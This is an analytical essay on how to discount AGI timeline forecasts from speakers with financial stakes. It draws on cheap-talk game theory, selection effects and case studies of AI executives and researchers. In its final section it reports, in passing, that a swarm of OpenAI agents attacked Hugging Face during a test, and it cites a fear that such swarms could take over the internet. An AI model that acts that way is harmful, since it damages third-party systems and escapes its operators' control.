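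Even so, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, and its authors have no AI company to promote. They may gain readers and donations from a dramatic story, but shares can't explain their error. Selection could explain it, if the people who write such scenarios already expect AGI soon. Selection might also be part of the reason the executives' dates were too early, so an analyst who attributed the whole error to their shares would overestimate incentive bias.

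Kokotajlo's earlier record is also a reason not to assume that a forecaster always errs in the same direction. In 2021 he described how AI might develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got most of it right, and two of the misses it lists were dates he set too late. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did in 2022.

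### From months to years

The correction assumes that someone who expects too much of next year's AI will also expect AGI too early. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives some evidence of a connection. It found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. If those predictions turn out too high, we have some reason to doubt the early AGI dates as well.

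But Epoch AI points out that people who agree about test scores can still disagree about AGI because they interpret the scores differently. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong similarly objected that software engineering involves much more than the separate coding tasks in the tests. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Amodei's prediction about code could therefore have been exactly right even if his date for AGI was far too early.

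The forecasts researchers gave in 2016 show that accuracy about individual AI milestones doesn't always carry over to dates for human-level AI. Their milestone forecasts were early about as often as late, but their median date for human-level AI was 2061 under one wording of the question and more than 70 years later under another, so at least one of those dates must be wrong. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that superforecasters' skill at predicting near-term politics may not extend to a new technology decades away.

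Incentives also change with how far ahead a forecast looks. A founder who promises AGI in five years has longer to raise money before anyone can check than one who promises something within six months. His bias about AGI could therefore be larger than his record on short-term forecasts suggests. It could also be smaller, since claims about what AI can do this year help to sell this year's product.

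The record may be skewed. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Failed predictions also make better news stories than successful ones. Suppose an executive makes 20 claims and ten come true on time. If reporters revive eight of the failures and two of the successes, a list built from news stories will show him wrong 80% of the time. The remedy is to record every claim when the speaker makes it and grade them all later. Taylor has already recorded many predictions for 2026 and beyond, so readers can grade those later without selecting them by outcome.

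Short deadlines also distort the errors. Something predicted for six months from now can arrive at most six months early, but it can arrive years late. The average error will then make even an unbiased forecaster look too optimistic. Ratios of actual to predicted time reduce this problem and suit a correction that works with logarithms, but they can give a very different answer.

Amodei's claim about code shows how much the correction depends on whether the error is measured in time or as a ratio. Redwood Research interpreted "three to six months" as implying a median of about four and a half months, and Anthropic seems to have needed 14 to 18 months to reach the milestone. Measured in time, he was about a year early. Adding a year to an executive's forecast of AGI in 3 years makes it 4, and the formula, with the original prior and a margin of 5 years, then gives a corrected date about 10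 years away. Measured as a ratio, the milestone took three to four times as long as he implied. The executive's 3 years become 9 to 12, and the corrected date is 13 to 15 years away. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2026, Amodei said that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That error would be small for a forecast of AGI in 20 years, but it is large for a forecast of three to six months.

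## Why a known bias cannot always be subtracted

The corrections so far treat a forecaster's bias as fixed, like the error of a clock that runs five minutes fast. But a forecaster, unlike a clock, might change when people start allowing for the error.

Suppose a founder privately expects AGI in 30 years and wants investors to think it is 25 years away. If they take him at his word, he says 25. Then an analyst publishes a finding that founders understate their timelines by five years, and investors start adding five years to every founder's forecast. They would now interpret 25 as 30, so he says 20 instead. If investors catch on and add ten years, he says 15. Each correction is accurate for the statements it was based on, but it stops working once founders adjust to it.

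The discount also hurts honest founders. If investors add ten years to founders' forecasts, a founder who expects AGI in 30 years and says so will leave them expecting it in 40. To convey his real estimate, he has to say 20, so the correction leads him to exaggerate when he otherwise wouldn't have.

This can't go on forever, because nobody can claim that AGI will arrive before today. Economists have worked out what an audience can still learn once each side anticipates what the other will do. They call communication "cheap talk" when a message is free to send and the audience can't check it when they receive it.

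### From exact dates to rough categories

Crawford and Sobel (1982) set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A speaker knows some fact that the audience doesn't. The audience knows how the speaker's interests differ from its own, and forms the best estimate it can from what she says. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, the speaker never reveals the exact fact, only which of several ranges it falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in part of the proof, and the theorem stands.

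In the simplest version, the fact is how near AGI is, on a scale from 0 (as far away as anyone thinks possible) to 1 (about to arrive). Before the speaker says anything, the audience considers every point on the scale equally likely. The audience wants its estimate to be right, and the speaker wants it to be too near by an amount *b*:

*audience's loss = (estimate − truth)²*

*speaker's loss = (estimate − truth − b)²*

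Let *b* be 0.1. If the audience believed exact numbers, a speaker who knew that the truth was 0.5 would say 0.6, so the audience can't believe them. But it can believe a speaker who chooses between only two words. Suppose speakers say "far" when the truth is below some cut-off *x* and "near" when it is above. If the audience hears "far", it knows only that the truth is between 0 and *x*, so it guesses the middle, *x*/2. If it hears "near", it guesses (1 + *x*)/2.

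A speaker who is exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two words, or speakers just to one side of it would switch. She would like the audience to believe *x + b*, so that point has to lie halfway between the two guesses:

*x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b*

With *b* at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the audience guesses 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker who knows that the truth is 0.2 would like the audience to believe 0.3. She says "far", which leads the audience to guess 0.15, because "near" would lead it to guess 0.65, which is much further from 0.3. She would like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available is too large. Dean (2017) derives the general solution for a bias in the opposite direction in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides.

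If 0 means that AGI is 50 years away and 1 means that it arrives today, a *b* of 0.1 is a bias of five years. The table shows the most an audience can learn from speakers with different biases.

| Speaker's bias | What the audience can learn | Audience's estimate (years away) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | More than 43 years, 27 to 43, or less than 27 | 47, 35 or 13 |
| 5 years | More than 35 years, or less | 42.5 or 17.5 |
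| 10 years | More than 45 years, or less | 47.5 or 22.5 |
| 12.5 years or more | Nothing | 25 |

A speaker who wants AGI to seem five years nearer than she expects, and who says "AGI in three years", has therefore told a wary audience only that she thinks it is less than 35 years away. Adding five years to her date would not recover her real estimate, because a speaker who expected AGI in 20 years would have said the same thing. Even a tiny bias makes near-term forecasts much less precise. If the bias is six months, the audience can distinguish seven ranges of dates, but the nearest range still spans 13 years.

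The ranges get wider towards the end that the speaker favours. With the five-year bias, "far" covers 15 years and "near" covers 35, so the audience's estimate has a standard deviation of about 4 years after "far" and about 10 after "near". A late date from someone who gains from early ones is therefore both more precise and more surprising than an early one.

The audience's estimate is right on average across all the possible truths, so the speaker fails to make AGI seem nearer, and she also loses the ability to be specific. If she could commit, before learning the truth, to reporting it, both she and the audience would be better off.

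The audience can't count on learning even this much. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) explains that cheap talk also always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the audience ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. He adds that the speaker can't convey any information if he always prefers the audience to have a higher estimate, whatever the truth. A founder who is about to sell all his shares may be in that position, because the sooner buyers expect AGI, the higher the price he gets.

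Most people aren't so indifferent to misleading others. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender who gains from a higher price but dislikes leaving people with beliefs she thinks are wrong, and shows that this brings back a version of Crawford and Sobel's model. Her bias, *b*, is inversely proportional to the strength of that dislike, whether it comes from conscience or from fear of being found out. Doubling the dislike halves *b*, and a speaker whose statements were uninformative may become worth listening to.

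### When exaggerating has a price

Subtracting a known bias can still work if the speaker has some reason to avoid making false statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists several possible reasons, including penalties for being caught, the effort of falsifying evidence and a plain aversion to lying.

Suppose a founder expects AGI in 30 years but wants investors to believe it will take 25. His loss is the square of the difference between the investors' estimate and 25 years, plus the square of the difference between his stated forecast and 30 years. Investors add five years to whatever forecast he gives.

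| He says | Investors believe | Loss from their belief | Cost of exaggerating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 26 | 31 | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| 25 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 24 | 29 | 16 | 36 | 52 |

His best choice is 25, and the investors correctly infer 30. Neither side has a reason to change, so the exaggeration is stable and a fixed correction removes it. If the penalty for exaggerating were half as large, he would exaggerate by ten years, and the right correction would be ten. Telling the truth is his worst option in the table, because investors would still correct for an exaggeration he hadn't made.

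Subtracting a known bias is less reliable when forecasts are already very short. If founders always named a date five years too early, one who expected AGI in three years would have to say that it arrived two years ago. Kartik shows that when claims have an upper limit, speakers far enough below it exaggerate in ways the audience can undo, and so reveal what they know, while those near it bunch together on the most extreme claims. The less speakers have to lose by lying, the more of them do this. AI company leaders' recent forecasts, one to four years away in the RAND review, are close to that limit, so subtraction is least reliable for them. These leaders probably also risk less by exaggerating about AGI than about a product due next spring, since customers will notice if the product is missing but may argue for years about whether something counts as AGI.

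Gullible listeners can discourage exaggeration, much as a penalty for lying would. A founder who wants people to expect AGI five years too early doesn't want the credulous ones to expect it twenty years too early, so he limits how far he exaggerates. In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) found an equilibrium in which naive listeners lead to inflated language and biased decisions, but also to more precise information than if everyone were wary. In that equilibrium, a sceptical investor learns more because other investors are misled.

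### When the audience is unsure of the stake

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the audience knows the speaker's bias, but people who read AGI forecasts often don't know who owns shares, or how many. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) examines what happens when investors can't tell whether an analyst's interests match their own. If they have any doubt, even a well-meaning analyst cannot reveal everything she knows. She can credibly pass on bad news under some conditions, but she can never credibly pass on good news.

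As a simplified example, suppose AGI is equally likely to come soon or late. Half of all speakers tell the truth, the other half have a financial stake and always say "soon", and the audience can't tell them apart. Everyone who says "late" is telling the truth, so the audience can be certain that AGI will come late. But of every 100 speakers, 75 will say "soon" on average, and only 50 of those will be right. When a speaker says "soon", the audience should therefore put the chance that AGI will come soon at two in three. This applies even to an honest professor with no shares, because speakers with a stake would have said the same thing.

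Investors seem to behave this way with stock analysts. *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts* (Blanes i Vidal, 2003) presents a similar model, which predicts that investors react more to bad news than to good, especially when they already suspect the analyst of bias. A large database of earnings forecasts supported both predictions. Hefei Wang found that analysts whose banks had ties to a company differed from other analysts only in how they used "Strong Buy", the most favourable category.

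Asking for comparisons instead of dates can reduce the problem, but doubt about the speaker's interests can undermine this method too. Sobel describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that a speaker can sometimes credibly rank several things even if she couldn't credibly report any one of them. An executive who gains equally from optimism about coding and about robotics has no reason to lie about which will come first, but one whose company sells coding tools and no robots might well prefer one ranking to the other. The audience therefore has to know that the executive gains equally. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites a later result, by Diehl and Kuzmics, that informative communication in this kind of model breaks down when the audience is uncertain about the speaker's preferences.

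### When the speaker has a reputation to keep

A speaker who wants people to trust her later forecasts has a reason not to exaggerate wildly now, but *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that this motive usually isn't enough to restore honesty. The expert in the paper's model has no stake in the outcome and only wants to look well informed to someone who will compare her report with what happened.

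In their simplest case, there are two possible outcomes and the expert has private evidence pointing to one of them. Suppose such evidence is right 70% of the time, and everyone initially gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. If the expert's evidence points to AGI arriving by then, her own probability should rise to about 37% by Bayes' rule. "No" is still the more likely answer, so she says "no" to improve her chance of looking right. An expert whose evidence points the other way also says "no", so the audience learns nothing from either. With evidence of this quality, experts can report honestly only if the initial probability is between 30% and 70%.

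Ottaviani and Sørensen found that honest reporting fails under almost all conditions when the evidence can take any value along a scale. In their main examples, experts are tempted to shade their reports towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme report suggests bad information. An audience that understands this can still learn something. In one case, where opinion about the outcome follows a bell curve, the expert can credibly report whether her evidence points above or below the general expectation. The audience's belief is then unbiased, but it contains less information than the expert had. Adding more experts doesn't by itself make any of them more candid.

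Concern for reputation replaces one distortion with another. A shareholder who wants to look well informed might give a less extreme date than her shares alone would favour, but also hide evidence that would make her stand out. If her colleagues do the same, their agreement partly reflects what each thought the others would say. Concern for reputation can also push forecasters away from the consensus. The economists Laster and colleagues studied moved away from it to win publicity, and Ottaviani and Sørensen found that experts who know how able they are may exaggerate their views, because able people tend to hold more extreme ones.

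The theory also needs an outcome to judge the expert by. An executive who predicts AGI in five years may have sold his shares or retired before anyone can check the forecast, and in the meantime people may judge him by signs that his own forecast has influenced. *Learning about analysts* (Rüdiger and Vigier, 2019) studies this problem among stock analysts, whose recommendations move the prices that traders use to evaluate them. If a confident AGI forecast helps raise an AI company's valuation, the higher valuation can look like evidence that the forecaster was right.

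### When rivals with opposite interests both speak

If a founder forecasts AGI in 2028 and a professional sceptic forecasts it in 2070, an audience could settle on the midpoint, 2049. But the audience learns nothing about when AGI will arrive from that midpoint if each forecaster would have given their date whatever the evidence.

Opposed speakers are much more useful when they can produce proof. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that when people try to influence a decision with verifiable information, and their interests conflict sharply enough, even an unsophisticated decision-maker can do well by listening to both sides. Almost any fact helps one side, and that side will bring it up. Competition alone isn't enough, because ten founders who all want AGI to seem near have the same reason to leave out the same discouraging result.

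The theory fits AGI badly because the sceptic has to know about that result to publish it, and the best evidence about unreleased models is inside the companies. An outsider can show that a public model fails at some task, but the company can reply that its next model doesn't.

A wary audience might instead draw conclusions from silence, though an AI company's silence is ambiguous. Sobel explains that if speakers can withhold evidence but can't fake it, the one with the best evidence will show it, then the one with the next best, and so on, until the audience can infer that anyone still silent has weak evidence. By this reasoning, a company that claims to be close to AGI and demonstrates nothing probably has little to demonstrate. But it may instead be staying silent to keep secrets from competitors or dangerous abilities from criminals.

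It is also easier to prove an ability than to prove a limit. Sobel points out that a pianist can prove she plays well by performing, but can't prove that she plays no better, because she might be holding back. Likewise, a company can show that its model completes a month of research unaided, but would struggle to prove that a model can't do this.

When speakers can't prove what they say, two are better than one only under narrow conditions. If both know the exact truth and their biases are small, each may be honest because a lie would contradict the other's report. But nobody has perfect information about AGI. Lu (2017) considered only equilibria that survive when speakers may observe the truth slightly wrongly, and found that several speakers, like one, reveal only a range. He concluded that the speakers most worth consulting have small biases in opposite directions. Two engineers with modest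 shareholdings in companies that are betting on different methods would fit this description better than a founder and his fiercest critic.

### How well the theory fits AGI

In Crawford and Sobel's model, one speaker addresses one audience. An AI executive's interview reaches investors, recruits, regulators and the public at once, and he may want them to believe different things. Suppose he wants investors to think AGI is ten years nearer than it is, and regulators to think it is five years further away so that they leave his company alone. If he cares equally about both, his best compromise is to make AGI seem 2.5 years nearer. On the 50-year scale, the public can then work out which of three ranges his real estimate falls in. In a private pitch, investors could distinguish only two ranges, one of which would cover 45 of the 50 years. Public statements may therefore be more informative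 than private ones, provided that the audience knows roughly how the executive weighs these interests. Audiences usually don't know this, so the problem Morgan and Stocken describe applies here too.

The model also assumes that the speaker knows the truth and chooses her words to manage what others believe. But many people at AI companies sincerely believe their early dates, even if their shares helped to persuade them. Sincerity makes subtraction more reliable, because a sincere speaker has no reason to change her forecast when others discount it. Suppose two engineers both say 2031 and would both have said 2036 without their shares. The first believes 2031, while the second believes 2036 and says 2031 to influence investors. An analyst who hears only "2031" can't tell which engineer is speaking. If investors start adding five years, the first still says 2031, and the correction rightly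 gives 2036. The second would have to say 2026 to make investors believe 2031.

Even people who choose their words strategically tend to be more honest than the theory predicts. Kartik notes that participants in laboratory versions of these games often reveal more than they would in equilibrium. The table of ranges is therefore better read as a warning about how much information could be lost than as an estimate of how much has been. Real audiences are also less alert than the one in the model, and the underwriters' clients in Michaely and Womack's study did worse as a result.

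How much a discount changes what people say also depends on who applies it. If an investor privately adds five years to a founder's date, the founder doesn't know about it and has no reason to respond. If a government wrote the same five years into a published rule for weighing company forecasts, every company with business before that government would have a reason to give earlier dates. Analysts would then need to estimate the bias again from statements made after the rule took effect, and companies could respond to the new figure too.

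## Judging a single statement by an interested speaker

Most readers encounter AGI forecasts one at a time. When an executive names a date in an interview, they have to decide how much to believe it without a survey of his colleagues or a list of his past errors. They can start by asking whether his financial stake matters, since it doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

### Arguments and testimony

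Suppose the executive says that AGI will arrive in three years and gives three reasons: published tests show that AI can complete longer and longer tasks; his company's next model, which nobody outside the company has seen, is well ahead of that trend; and he sees no serious obstacle remaining. Readers can look up the published tests and redraw the trend themselves, so that part is an argument, and his shares have no bearing on it. They have only his word for the unseen model's performance and the lack of obstacles, so those parts are testimony.

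The ad hominem fallacy is the mistake of rejecting an argument because of who makes it. A critic would commit it by dismissing the published trend because the executive owns shares, but not by doubting his account of the unseen model for the same reason. Lawyers raise the same kind of doubt when they point out that a witness will inherit a house if the defendant goes to prison. Her interest matters because the jurors have only her word for what she saw, and it would matter much less if she produced a dated photograph.

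To separate the two, readers can imagine that the statement came in an unsigned letter. The published trend would be just as convincing, but the claim about the unseen model would be almost worthless as evidence, because the only reason to believe it was the speaker's position at the company, which also gives him his financial stake.

A stake can still matter when readers can check every reason the speaker gives. Suppose the company ran 20 tests and the executive cites the five on which its models improved fastest. A reader who checks those five graphs will find them accurate. The stake is irrelevant only if readers can also find out what he left out. Few readers have time to do that, so for most, even a published argument works much like testimony until somebody without a stake has gone through it.

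### Three ways to treat company leaders

Some critics would disregard AI company leaders altogether. They say that nobody consults tobacco executives about the safety of cigarettes, and that plenty of forecasters work outside the companies. Many of those outsiders are sceptical. Barfield mentions a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

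The tobacco comparison concerns a product's harm, whereas an AGI forecast concerns what a product will be able to do. Someone who wanted to know how fast cars will be in five years might sensibly ask a carmaker. As critics point out, carmakers also gain from exaggerating, for instance when a government is deciding whom to subsidise. That is a reason to adjust the carmaker's estimate downward, but it would justify ignoring the estimate only if outsiders knew nearly as much about future engines.

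80,000 Hours gives company leaders partial weight. It compares five groups and finds something wrong with each of them.

| Group | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | See the next generation of AI first; most accurate about recent progress | Selected for optimism; gain from hype; no forecasting expertise; too optimistic in the past |
| Published AI researchers | Understand the technology; less selection | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already proved wrong |
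| Metaculus users | Skilled at near-term forecasts; interested in AI | Seem selected for that interest; near-term skill may not carry over |
| Superforecasters | Skilled at near-term forecasts | Know less about AI; answered before ChatGPT; some forecasts already proved wrong |
| Samotsvety | Excellent forecasting record; know more about AI | Selected for thinking AI important; near-term skill may not carry over |

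80,000 Hours criticizes only the company leaders for gaining from hype, but excluding every group with a serious weakness would leave nobody. It gives some weight to all five groups and guesses that progress will be slower than the leaders expect, "but maybe only by a few years". It doesn't say how much weight each group should get, and it prefers to estimate a date directly from the evidence about AI, relying on testimony only where arguments aren't enough.

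A forecast can justify some preparation even if it deserves only partial weight. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI risk at Cambridge, told Barfield that Altman and Amodei may be too optimistic about dates, but that people would spend some time planning for another pandemic if there were a chance of one by 2030. A person can accept this argument for planning while thinking that Altman and Amodei are probably wrong.

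Others think that leaders' statements deserve extra weight because leaders see unreleased systems. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejects the suspicion that Amodei is protecting his company's market position, and sees him as someone "unusually close to the frontier" who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Albergotti (2025), drawing on years of listening to corporate spin, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Albergotti may well be right, but sincere people can also persuade themselves to believe dates that suit their interests.

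The advantage of seeing models early is also temporary. If insiders see each model six months before the public, an outsider who waits six months will know what insiders know today. An executive who says in January that an unseen model has changed his mind should be able to point to that model in July. If outsiders are unmoved by it, he didn't deserve the extra weight. So early access should help most with forecasts about the next year, though even Amodei's short-range claim about AI-written code came true roughly a year late. It helps less with forecasts of AGI if the date depends on problems that nobody inside or outside the companies has solved.

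Partial weight seems the most defensible of the three, but the right amount varies by statement. Five questions can help set it.

### Does the statement cost the speaker anything?

On 2 July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, had advanced more slowly than he expected over at least the previous four months. Reuters heard a recording, and its report appeared in The Straits Times as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026). Meta was on course to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure that year, so he had good reason to want people to believe the opposite. An admission like this can be more precise evidence than a boast, because few people with his interests would make it unless they had to.

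But Zuckerberg was also explaining a reorganisation that had gone badly. Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce in May and moved some 7,000 people to AI teams. When executives planned this in January and February, he said, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Saying that the technology disappointed him is less embarrassing for a chief executive than saying that he misjudged it. He also softened the bad news by promising that Meta would start to see larger benefits within three to six months.

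A chief executive's admission that AI agents have disappointed is weaker evidence when it also excuses a botched reorganisation. Suppose that chief executives whose agents have disappointed admit it to staff 20% of the time, and that those whose agents have done well claim disappointment only 2% of the time. A reader who started at even odds should then be 91% sure that the agents had disappointed. If the 2% rises to 10% because some executives blame the technology for a botched reorganisation, the reader should be only 67% sure.

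Readers also have to check what the speaker has conceded. Zuckerberg was talking about four months of progress in one kind of product, so someone could accept everything he said and still expect AGI by 2030.

### Do other audiences hear the same thing?

A company that tells reporters AGI is two years away should have trouble explaining a financial plan that shows ordinary growth for the next five years. It might reply that customers take years to adopt new technology. It might also reply that lenders wouldn't believe a plan with faster growth, but it would then be admitting that it chooses its forecasts to suit the audience.

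Legal filings are useful for this comparison because a company can face penalties for misleading investors. In the draft prospectus for its 2026 share offering, Anthropic described a coming "Powerful AI" that can outdo top human experts in nearly every intellectual field and run for weeks with little or no human help, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that in the public version, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and devoted nearly a third of the 335 pages to risks of all kinds. What Anthropic told investors broadly matched what Amodei had been saying elsewhere.

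The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because leaving a risk out of a prospectus is more dangerous for a company than overstating one. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, explained in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that once the SEC has signed off on a company's disclosures, they limit its liability for fraud if disaster strikes. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore want the prospectus to list human extinction as a risk even if the company's executives thought it very unlikely. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

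Counting pages can also mislead in the other direction. The AI blogger thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus closely and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger so that Anthropic will sound like a normal company. A better comparison would check whether executives give investors, staff and regulators the same number for one specific claim, such as the chance of AGI by 2030, but they seldom give any of these groups a number.

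Executives' private statements are even harder to compare. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, a reader who discounts their public warnings as hype is correcting in the wrong direction. But his account is also testimony, from one person, about conversations that nobody else can check.

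### Does the date move, or the definition?

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that in two or three years an AI might seem like a well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. In early 2025 he wrote that AI might resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. In January 2026 he argued that powerful AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. Each forecast put a major advance about two years away, and Anthropic raised a great deal of money between the first and the last.

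Much of the change in his dates comes from a change in the definition. The 2023 forecast, which was arguably correct, was for an AI that could hold a conversation for an hour, which is far easier than doing a genius's work. Between early 2025 and January 2026 the description of the AI changed much less, and the date slipped by perhaps a year. Even that slip is uncertain, because he hedged both times. He looks much less reliable if the dates are compared without their definitions.

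A speaker who needs money can benefit from a shifting definition of AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that vaguely defined technologies recover from disappointment more easily because their promoters can change what they are promising, which is hard to do with something as narrowly defined as insulin. OpenAI has used both its charter's definition of AGI and a contract's profit-based definition, and a forecast that fails under one could succeed under the other.

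Checking whether a company's forecast changes coincide with its funding rounds is less informative than it sounds. Suppose a company announces a funding round, a share sale or a large contract four times a year, at even intervals, and a critic treats any forecast change within six weeks before or after an announcement as suspicious. Those periods cover 48 weeks of the year, so almost any change will look suspicious. Good results can also lead a company both to forecast an earlier date and to raise money. The critic would do better to compare the company with a rival that saw similar progress but wasn't raising money.

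A speaker may also have a motive other than money. In May 2026 Hassabis reportedly moved his date for AGI from shortly after 2030 to 2029, and acknowledged that such forecasts are meant to provoke governments and economists into action. *How to Read AGI Timeline Forecasts as Compliance and Investment Signals*, a blog post by the company Tech Jacks Solutions, is the source of this account, and it rates its own evidence as very weak because all of it comes from one interview. If the account is accurate, a critic should compare his dates with the legislative calendar. But someone who uses a forecast to alarm a government may still believe it.

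### Did the view come before the stake?

In 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg wrote on his blog that 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI and that his average estimate was 2028. In 2023, long after Google had bought DeepMind, he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. His DeepMind shares can't explain the original forecast, because he made it before the company existed.

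Legg's financial interests may still have helped to preserve his forecast. Keeping the same date for 14 years could show remarkable foresight, or it could show that the forecaster had stopped looking for reasons to change it. Anyone who had built a career on that date would find such reasons unwelcome. Legg was also working on machine intelligence before 2009, so he had professional hopes for it even when he had no shares.

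Old forecasts are also subject to selection. Suppose that in 2009 a hundred researchers had each written down a date for AGI, with the dates spread evenly from 2020 to 2100. Those who chose the 2020s would have been the most likely to start AGI companies, and people would now be looking up their old blogs. A founder's early forecast is good evidence that he didn't invent his view to raise money, but it is not much evidence that the view is right.

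### Did the view change when the stake did?

If someone's shares or salary explain their AGI forecast, the forecast should shift once they no longer have them. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares. He expected AGI soon both before he joined and after he left, so his shares are a poor explanation for his forecast. He then helped to run an organisation that publishes AI forecasts, which gave him a different interest in the subject.

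Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023, saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. He had recently cut his estimate for human-level AI from 30–50 years to 5–20. Since he changed his mind before he resigned, the end of his salary can't have caused the change, and the impressive new models released that spring are an obvious alternative explanation. He was also 75, an age at which many people retire anyway.

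LeCun's case is more informative because his financial interest reversed. He doubted language models while he worked at Meta, and he still doubted them after he left for a company that needs them to fail. His doubts therefore probably don't depend on his financial interest in either job.

Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which implies that he thinks AI vastly more capable than people could arrive before 2030. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that he had given up his Anthropic equity. He had worked there for only four months, and staff have to stay for six before they own any of their shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He accused both companies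 of acting irresponsibly, so he was also criticizing a company he owned shares in, though a suspicious reader could say that he gains by damaging OpenAI's rival.

His critics have looked for other motives. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a polemic against Anthropic, claims that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. Even if that is true, people also hire publicists to promote things they believe. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads a safety team there, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The two had different stakes but gave similar warnings, so Anthropic shares probably don't explain them. But both had chosen to work at Anthropic, and one reason people work there is that they expect very powerful AI soon.

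None of the four abandoned an early date after they no longer had a financial stake in it. That is mildly reassuring, but people who leave a company and make news usually have something dramatic to say. An engineer who resigned and quietly decided that AGI was 40 years away would be much harder to find.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, urged the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Outlook India's *Why AI's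 Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft of its prospectus.

The essay mixes argument with testimony. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings, so readers can judge that part without trusting Amodei. They have to take much more on trust when the essay describes how much AI is speeding up work inside Anthropic, and the figure of 6 to 12 months is simply his judgement.

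People immediately disagreed about his motives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found a range of views, with some people seeing the proposal as a marketing ploy ahead of the share offering and others thinking it was nowhere near strong enough.

There is a good case that the essay was costly to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reported speculation that the company would have to amend its prospectus, accept a lower valuation or postpone the offering. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic also has to pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing it has ordered, even if business is bad. A company with fixed costs that large would suffer if progress slowed and revenue slowed with it.

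The cost is hard to measure. Yeni Şafak put the expected valuation at $2 trillion in mid-August and about $1.5 trillion when the prospectus became public. But quarterly revenue growth had meanwhile fallen from 145% to 45%, which could explain the drop even if the essay had no effect. On 30 September, more than two weeks after the essay appeared, Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) still reported a target of $2 trillion.

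The other reading is that the slowdown would serve Anthropic. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a company in the lead gives up little by proposing that everyone slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect large, established companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

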